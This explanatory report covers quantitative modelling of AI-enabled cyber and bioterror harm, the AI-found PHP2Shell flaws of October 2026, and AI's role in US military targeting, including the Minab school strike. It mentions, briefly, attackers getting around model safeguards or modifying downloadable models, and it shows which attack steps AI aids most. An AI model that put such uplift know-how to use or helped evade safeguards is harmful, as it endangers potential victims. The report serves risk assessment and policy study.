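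Capability thresholds are much less useful for weak systems in dangerous jobs. OpenAI's "net new" condition excludes harms that people could already have caused in the same way with 2021 technology, so it would probably exclude the chlorine accident. The plant's operators and regulators would have to prevent that accident, and they could require a second sensor and a dose limit without knowing anything about frontier AI research.

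## Calculating harm from a measured capability

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer learns that some kind of harm has become easier to cause, but not how much more of it to expect. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a way to convert a model's test scores into an expected amount of harm per year. Their group, SaferAI, has also applied the method to cyberattacks, and a researcher at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, has made a similar estimate for biological attacks. All of this work relies heavily on expert guesses, because few attacks have clearly depended on AI.

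### The formula

The method multiplies four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Some invented figures show how it works. Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $50 million:

20 × 2 × 5% × $50 million = $100 million a year

AI then draws in more groups, speeds up their work, makes each attempt likelier to succeed and helps them do more damage:

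30 × 3 × 8% × $60 million = $432 million a year

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the total more than quadruples because the increases multiply (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.2 = 4.32). A developer that counted only the higher chance of success, the factor most directly related to a test of hacking skill, would have predicted $160 million.

### From a test score to an estimate

Researchers begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, so they kept a small number that were realistic and resembled past attacks. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones that AI might make possible.

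They then break each scenario into the four factors, and the chance of success into steps. If an attacker must get through three steps, with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. If AI raises only the last chance to 40%, the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time, as in the example above. AI can help most at the steps where attackers usually fail, since a step that already works 90% of the time has little room to improve. If an attacker can try several routes, only one has to work. Two independent ways into a network, each with a 30% chance of success, give a combined chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

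The next step is to estimate the baseline, which is the harm to expect if attackers have no useful AI. The researchers base it on crime statistics and past incidents, and ask a specialist to review the result. To check that one reviewer was paying attention, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test was small. The baseline is harder to define for a misaligned system acting alone, because without the AI there would be no attack.

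The researchers also need an indicator of what the AI can do. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run on a new model. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would provide better evidence, but they are expensive and their results are soon out of date.

No data connect a benchmark score to the success rate of real criminals, so experts have to estimate the connection. For each factor, they consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to break into the network if it had full access to an AI and the given task were the hardest that AI could reliably do. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They then discuss and revise their answers. When a new model is tested, the researchers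 can look up its score and read off the corresponding values.

Finally, they combine the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeats the multiplication many times, each time drawing a random value for every factor from the range an expert considers plausible. One run might use 25 groups and a 6% success rate, and the next 40 groups and 3%. The spread of results indicates how uncertain the total is. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so one person's view of the attackers is never combined with another's view of the damage.

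The simulation still leaves out some connections between factors. For instance, easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers, but the model doesn't link the two. If they rise together, the true expected harm is higher than the estimate.

### From a yearly total to a single catastrophe

One cannot tell from a yearly total whether any single event will pass $1 billion, the threshold in the California and New York laws. A thousand frauds costing $2 million each would add up to $2 billion, though each would fall far below the threshold.

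In the invented example with AI, 90 attempts a year lead to an average of 7.2 successes. If every success costs exactly $60 million, none can ever reach $1 billion. But suppose that 99% of successes cost about $40 million and the other 1% cost $2 billion. The average is still $60 million and the expected yearly total is still $432 million, but now there is a real chance of a catastrophe. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one event above the limit is

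1 − (1 − p × q)^n

where n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the share of successes that exceed the limit. Here that gives 1 − (1 − 0.08 × 0.01)^90, or about 7% a year. With the figures for the world without AI and the same q, it is about 2%.

Attempts are often not independent. If thirty groups exploit the same flaw in the same week, their successes will cluster, and a court might treat thirty moderate losses as one very large incident.

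The method is weakest at estimating q, the quantity that matters most for catastrophes. Experts estimate the average damage and how unsure they are about that average, but these estimates give little information about the worst cases. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate total harm when rare disasters account for much of it, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

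Their simulation also covers only uncertainty about the true values of the factors. It leaves out random variation, which would make some years much worse than others even if every factor were known exactly. So 90% confidence that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year does not imply a 90% chance that next year's losses will exceed $1 billion. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, each run would need a second stage that simulates individual attacks and records the largest loss. The estimate would be the share of runs in which that loss exceeds $1 billion. The researchers list a two-stage simulation as a possible extension but have not used one.

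### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|
| A lone amateur | Phishing and altered invoices |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with purchased passwords |
| | Phishing for passwords to sell |
| About ten professional criminals | Flooding a bank or similar company with internet traffic |
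| | Ransomware against a small company |
| | Ransomware against a large company |
| A leading state's hackers | Blackout at a regional power company |
| | Blackout at a power company serving several states |
| A top state's best hackers | Theft of weapons designs |

Only the larger blackout scenario is explicitly meant to cause billions of dollars in losses from one attack. In it, hackers cut power to about a million customers in the United States. Most of the other scenarios add to yearly harm through many smaller crimes. The study measures all harm in dollars, so it has no separate figure for deaths, such as those of hospital patients during a blackout.

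The researchers used two benchmarks of about 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on it.

They compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first represented the best systems of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and a system built on OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5% of BountyBench's tasks. The second was a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task on both benchmarks.

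The conversion from score to level was crude. The o3 system solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, noted that the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones. Any method that ranks tasks on a single scale of difficulty will have this problem, because the tasks that are difficult for AI systems differ from those that are difficult for people.

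#### Which factors rose

The AI of October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Expected harm was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could complete every task on both benchmarks. The estimates for the large blackout assumed that existing AI could not help much with sophisticated break-ins but that the hypothetical AI probably could.

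Expected harm fell for ransomware against large companies and for the theft of weapons designs. One proposed explanation is that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled hackers. Another is that most of the estimates came from an AI model, which often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The narrower ranges cut off the worst outcomes and lowered the average. The drop is not good evidence that AI protects large companies from ransomware.

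To find out which factor mattered most, the researchers compared the logarithms of the increases, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In the invented example, the higher chance of success would account for 32% of the rise, the extra attackers and extra attempts for 28% each, and the greater damage for 12%. In the real study, the most important factor varied, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker, partly because criminals who attack more often are more likely to attract the police. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage.

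The study gives only mixed support to the idea that AI will let attackers take on bigger targets. More groups attacked small companies with ransomware, but the number attacking large ones barely changed. For power companies, AI drew more attackers towards large targets, but successful attacks on large targets rose less than those on small ones.

#### Human experts and simulated ones

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, a process that takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts and had one human specialist check the answers for implausible values.

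On the scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage were as much as 70% lower. These estimates are multiplied together, so the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times as large in the human estimates. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the study seriously underestimates the harm AI adds, though nobody knows whether the human estimates are right.

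The humans made mistakes. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which makes no sense when the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can.

The human estimators disagreed most about the factors with no upper limit, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A few very bad outcomes dominated their estimates so much that the average total exceeded at least three-quarters of the simulated results. Some estimators also doubted that technical skill was the main obstacle for new ransomware criminals. The ransomware gang LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an AI system that writes malicious code would not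 lower that barrier.

Because of this uncertainty, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. The study is more useful for showing where experts disagree and which measurements would most help resolve those disagreements.

#### What newer models change

The study's "current" level was probably too low even when the study came out, because the BountyBench scores did not cover the latest models, and it is certainly too low now. GPT-6 Astra's successes against Chrome and an operating system came in different tests, so they cannot serve as direct inputs to the study's model. But they suggest that the hypothetical AI at the top of the study's scale now describes the leading systems better than the level based on October 2025 does.

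That would mean using the higher estimates. It also creates a problem for the method, which needs benchmarks that the best models cannot yet complete. Once several models can do every task, they all get the same estimate, however much they differ in ability. Researchers would then have to choose harder benchmarks and ask the experts all the questions again.

Criminals may not be able to use every ability that a model's score reflects. The study assumes they can, either by getting around safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. If OpenAI's limits on who can use Astra's most advanced functions work, the estimate for Astra should be multiplied by the chance that an attacker gets full access anyway. The study omits this factor because people were still regularly defeating such safeguards in 2025.

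### An estimate for biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes a comparable estimate for biological attacks in which a single person or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model begins with the number of people at different levels of scientific training. It then estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

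Righetti compares the present risk with a world in which AI provides good coaching in both laboratory work and planning. The laboratory threshold is met if a randomized trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus. In the model, this raises the share of graduates who can do so from about 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the small fraction of them who try. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and made their own estimates.

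| | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers: chance of an epidemic per year | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Righetti: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

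The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. If AI also helped people find dangerous new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range of 3,000 to almost a million. All these estimates assume that nobody adds further protections. The reviewers' central figures are fairly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read the analysis first, which may have influenced them.

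The expected toll of 14,000 deaths is an annual average, so it does not show whether a single epidemic would be an intermediate-scale catastrophe. In about 99 years out of 100, no such epidemic happens. When one does, Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, above the upper limit for an intermediate-scale catastrophe. The range runs from 100,000 to 10 million, so only its lower part falls within the intermediate range. The model excludes attacks more likely to stay regional, such as those with anthrax, which Righetti says need a separate analysis.

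Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the $100 billion is a yearly average, while the definition concerns the size of a harm. Someone who cares mainly about the worst case would be alarmed well before the average reached that level.

The inputs are also harder to measure than those for cyberattacks. There are too few past biological attacks for a reliable baseline, and hardly anyone can run a realistic trial. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, pointed out that biological data vary with place and conditions, and that tacit laboratory knowledge makes AI's contribution hard to quantify. OpenAI's written laboratory tests do not directly show whether a model has crossed Righetti's threshold, because a model can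 answer questions well without being able to teach a beginner to do the work.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case involving PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, provides a rough check on how much harm follows when AI becomes good at finding software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July and found an exploitable flaw on 11 August. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but had not worked out how to exploit or fix it. A human researcher decided where the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, should look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026).

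Another company, Wiz, found a related flaw. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without a password. PHP's maintainers planned to announce the fixes on 22 October but released them a day early after word leaked. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution.

Mass break-ins did not follow. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack by 22 October. Two days later, attackers ran commands on three decoy servers that a researcher had set up in a way that made attacks easier, according to Clubic's *PHP2Shell* (2026). On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency added both flaws to its list of those used in real attacks. At about that time, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks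 remain elusive* still reported no mass attacks.

TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) soon reported a more serious campaign, in which hackers combined a PHP flaw with a Linux flaw to break into 25 servers, some of which allegedly belonged to organizations affiliated with the US government. The campaign began on 23 October, two days after the fix. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, despite millions of attempts.

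With 25 successes in two million attempts, the chance of success in the formula would be one in 80,000. That rate is only illustrative, because many of the attempts were not attacks. Fastly, a company that filters internet traffic, recorded about 250,000 requests in a day and a half from tools named after the flaws. About a third of them identified themselves as defensive checks, according to Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

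TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a researcher who says most of the published attack programs did not work reliably on real systems. Many were AI-generated, often by people who lacked the expertise to make them work. Attacks failed largely because computers shuffle the location of code in their memory, so an attacker has to find the right location before running a command. A flaw that a skilled team can exploit in a laboratory may therefore add little, at least for a while, to the harm ordinary criminals can do.

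The count of confirmed break-ins is probably too low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* explains that one version of the attack can copy passwords and keys from a server's memory without running any code on the server, so the victim may find no trace of it. Criminals often use or sell stolen passwords weeks later. Many servers also remained exposed. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations run unsupported versions. In November, researchers using AI found another serious PHP flaw, but there were no known attacks using it as of the 24th, according to The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026).

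This was also a fairly favourable case, because defenders found the flaws first and had two months to prepare. If criminals had found them first, the shuffling of memory would still have slowed them down, but no fix would have existed and few people would have been looking for break-ins. The cyber study estimates how AI helps attackers but assumes that defences stay the same, so it would miss both the benefit of defenders finding a flaw early and the danger of their finding it late.

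The formula also leaves out harm from attacks that never succeed. Some government services and banks were unavailable for a time because their operators feared a break-in, and the calculation would not include the resulting losses.

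## Errors in AI-assisted military targeting

Unlike criminals or terrorists, who may need AI to supply skills they lack, armies already have the skills and weapons and use AI mainly to choose targets faster. The danger is that armies kill people they never meant to hit. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. AI software was part of the targeting process, but serving and former officials and the software's maker disagree about how much it contributed to the mistake.

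### From sensor to strike

Soldiers call the steps that lead to an attack a kill chain. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a common version as "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Analysts notice something of military interest, pin it to a place and time, and follow it if it moves. Officers then decide whether to attack it and with what weapon. After the attack, someone is supposed to check what the weapon hit.

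The US military now does much of this work with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained AI to recognize objects in drone video. Google worked on the programme first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war.

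AI is used at several stages of targeting. Computer vision software marks vehicles, people and buildings in drone and satellite images. Maven combines these detections with radar and intercepted signals on one screen. It also classifies possible targets, ranks them and recommends weapons, so a planner can prepare a strike in minutes instead of hours or days.

During the opening attack on Iran, Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times. The New York Times (2026) described a more limited role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. Anthropic and the Pentagon later had a dispute over terms of use, and Claude is no longer used on defence platforms except for some intelligence work, according to NDTV's *AI Models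 Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Language models were introduced to targeting after computer vision, and Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the military has adopted them much faster than anyone can test them for real use.

People still make the final targeting decision, but how much AI does before that depends on the target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The military usually selects fixed bases from a list that it has compiled over decades and its lawyers have examined.

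### How the process goes wrong

Vision models can misidentify objects in images. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. In 2021, an experimental Air Force system was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence, because its training data had not prepared it for real conditions. Newer models are probably much better, but their stated confidence may still be a poor guide to their accuracy in unfamiliar places.

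Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful death. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Maven was right that there was a vehicle, but a survivor, Barakat, says he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. Shabibi reports that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

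A model can also work as designed and still select the wrong target because its records are out of date. Outdated records caused targeting errors long before AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Software that merges sources could make such an error more convincing, because three reports based on the same old entry may look like three independent pieces of evidence.

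People tend to accept a computer's advice without checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile systems wrongly classified a British jet and an American jet as incoming missiles. The crews, who had learned to trust the software, shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

Speed can weaken human review even when reviewers are careful. Suppose 20 reviewers work 12 hours a day for three days on a list of 1,000 targets. That allows 43 minutes of one person's time per target. If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander must all review every target, they have less than nine minutes each on average. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may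 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Adding more reviewers helps only if they have different information. If five people each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a wrong target, all five will miss only about 3% of errors. If all five rely on the same outdated entry and nobody checks another source, they will miss nearly every error of that kind.

### The Minab school strike

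The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the compound. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall appeared between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Military Times. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school had a website and was active on social media.

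US intelligence still had the site on record as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noted changes there in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. In 2020 a government watchdog called its deficiencies "long-standing", and its replacement is years behind schedule. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the agency responsible for these records until President Trump made it a major target.

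After negotiations with Iran collapsed in February, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the school. Confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. US Central Command, which ran the operation, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

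The military missed other chances to catch the mistake. Its target-development platform had built-in alerts telling users to reverify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that people ignored these alerts for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), also citing CNN, reports that senior commanders did not want to delay the target lists significantly. A commander can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind each target. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a campaign. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Central Command vetted targets in some form before the war, but it is unclear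 whether it started the optional process.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to a Hindustan Times summary of Bloomberg's September report on the Pentagon inquiry.

The number of dead remains uncertain. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no complete list of the victims. The newest account, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), puts the toll at 156. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* attributes the same figure to Amnesty International, which relied on Iranian data that outsiders could not verify. In March The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175.

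| Total dead | Children | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 120 | Amnesty International, from Iranian data |
| At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 | UN and Iranian officials, cited by Military Times |
| At least 175 | Most of the dead | The Intercept |
| 182 | 168 | Iranian state media, cited by The New Arab |
| Nearly 200 | About 120 | Los Angeles Times |
| Not given | 123 | Bloomberg, cited by Hindustan Times |

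The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, perhaps because someone confused the two. All the totals are high enough to qualify as an intermediate-scale catastrophe. It is less clear whether the strike could count under the California and New York laws, since both exclude lawful federal activity. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

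### Whether people or software were to blame

By March, Pentagon investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Trump said in June that he did not think it was. The investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by late November. An official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Most of what is publicly known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials.

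Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, said in March that people, not AI, were to blame. In their view, intelligence staff had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. They thought AI probably would not have made this mistake.

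Bloomberg's September report, which drew on officials involved in the inquiry, listed several problems: outdated images, gaps in information about the site, too little time, cuts to civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

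These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Everyone agrees that the record was wrong, and nobody has shown that an AI model mistook the school for a base or chose it without human involvement. Maven could have worked as Palantir intended and still contributed to the strike, because staff who believed the software was checking old records would have had less reason to do so themselves.

Bloomberg's version probably deserves more weight than the March account, because it came later and from officials with access to the inquiry. But they may have reasons to blame software instead of commanders. CNN's report of ignored alerts is hard to reconcile with the over-reliance explanation, since people who get an alert to check a record can't easily claim they trusted the software to check it. Perhaps some people dismissed the alerts and others later assumed that Maven had found nothing wrong.

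It is also hard to know what would have happened without AI. The false record existed years before the war, and a human planner could have chosen the same site from the same list. A slower process might have left the site for later, or given someone time to look it up. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

People can make mistakes of this size without AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He warned that AI could speed up this kind of error if it merely copies the way people already work.

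### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One disaster can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. Shabibi tried to measure its effect in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, by comparing Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row is calculated from them by division.

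| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but chance alone could fairly easily explain that rise, because only about 9 strikes harmed civilians before Maven and a little over 30 did after.

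Changes in policy make the comparison much harder to interpret. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explains that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. His administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even without AI. The looser rules also applied for about nine months of the period before Maven, so comparing the two periods does not separate the effects of policy and technology.

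The death counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so observers may attribute another country's strike to the United States. Airwars' earlier page *US Forces in Somalia* put the minimum for the whole campaign since 2007 at 91 civilian deaths. Shabibi's minimum for just four years is 104, presumably because he included reports that were excluded from the earlier count as too weak. The US military had confirmed five deaths.

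A better study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In 2024, however, a Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify targets for a set of strikes in Iraq. The US later accepted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

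Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows that Maven reduced civilian harm. This is a fair reading of the data, which also do not show that Maven increased civilian harm. The data are consistent with Maven having helped the military find and attack more targets, as its designers intended.

### How volume adds up

A low error rate can still cost many lives if an army attacks enough targets. Take some invented figures:

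1,000 targets × 0.5% wrong × 30 deaths per wrong target = 150 deaths

Only five targets are wrong, and 995 are right. Now suppose that before AI the same army could handle only 100 targets and got 1% of them wrong:

100 targets × 1% wrong × 30 deaths per wrong target = 30 deaths

If AI halved the error rate but multiplied the number of targets by ten, civilian deaths would be five times as high, assuming each error killed as many people as before. To reduce total deaths, AI would have to cut the error rate by a larger factor than it increases strikes. The US military struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, according to O'Connor. At an invented error rate of 0.5%, with 30 civilians killed per error, 65 of those targets would be wrong and 1,950 civilians would die. Nobody outside the military knows the real error rate, and the military may not know it either.

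Faster targeting might shorten a war and save more lives than it takes, but the Iran war had lasted nearly nine months by late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

An error rate of 0.5% is also hard to detect. If an inspector checks 100 targets at random, she has about a 61% chance of finding no errors (0.995^100). She would have to check about 600 and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%. Lewis argues that militaries must assess the effects of operations that use AI, because otherwise they can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse.

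As with cyberattacks, an average does not show how bad the worst single events can be, and errors may cluster. At Minab, the database was not connected to the tool where analysts record changes. The same fault can leave many other sites mislabeled, and an army that attacks everything on its list in a day will not learn from the first mistake in time to prevent the rest.

### Whether AI could reduce errors

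Minab itself is a strong argument for using more AI. The evidence that the site was a school was on the internet, in recent satellite images and in the analyst's remark, and software can search all three much faster than people can. Starting in 2017, the Pentagon updated several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model took about 11 minutes to assess some 37,000 words of simulated social media posts, which a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. This test measured how well models link and classify people's accounts, so it is better evidence of speed than of skill at checking targets.

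Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. The Pentagon announced an effort of this kind in June. After the strike, Palantir built tools for Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published evidence that these tools reduce civilian deaths.

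Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, showed leading models satellite images of the Minab area and asked each one 32 times to identify military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 trials, and OpenAI's models never did. The images dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall between the school and the base, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

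The test doesn't show that Claude chose the school in February, and it was much simpler than real targeting. The researchers left out legal checks and human oversight, and had no access to the military's own versions of the models. They counted the school as marked if a model's box covered it, so a loose box around the neighbouring base could count against the model. A model can also avoid marking a school by marking very little. Still, the gap between 22 and zero suggests that an army can't assume an advanced model will recognize a school from above, so it would have to test the particular model on the particular task.

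### The capability this route requires

AI needs very little ability to contribute to a targeting disaster. Early Maven models were sometimes less than 30% accurate in new terrain, but the military was using Maven in real operations by 2019. At Minab, software that could only merge and rank existing records quickly would have been enough to pass on the error. The military supplies the missiles and the authority to fire them. The developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities cover very different skills.

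A better model doing the same job would probably not have saved the school. More accurate ranking does not help if the record wrongly describes a school as a naval base and the ranking system has no information that contradicts it. A model used to challenge each target, with access to the internet, new images and the 2019 remark, might well have found the mistake. But someone would still have had to act on its warning, and CNN's sources say people ignored the alerts they already had.

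A simpler safeguard would have blocked any target whose intelligence nobody had verified recently. This only requires a computer to compare two dates, so it needs no AI. It would have kept the school off the strike list until someone looked at it again, unless a commander overrode the block. It would also have delayed every other target with an old record, and commanders reportedly ignored the alerts to avoid delay.

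## AI advice and escalation in a military crisis

A targeting error such as the Minab strike kills the people in the wrong building. In a crisis between armed rivals, an error may do most of its harm later, because the other side can strike back and start a war that neither government wanted. AI could contribute by raising a false alarm, misreading an opponent or recommending an attack. Governments rarely disclose the advice they act on in a crisis, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and from false alarms that happened long before modern AI.

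### How errors widen a conflict

The American political scientist Barry Posen wrote the classic works on inadvertent escalation, a 1982 article and a 1991 book, *Inadvertent Escalation*. He argued that a conventional war could turn nuclear without either government intending it, mainly because ordinary military operations can threaten an enemy's nuclear forces as a side effect. For example, NATO ships hunting Soviet attack submarines in northern waters might also sink submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could take this as an attempt to disarm them and feel pressure to use their remaining missiles before losing those too.

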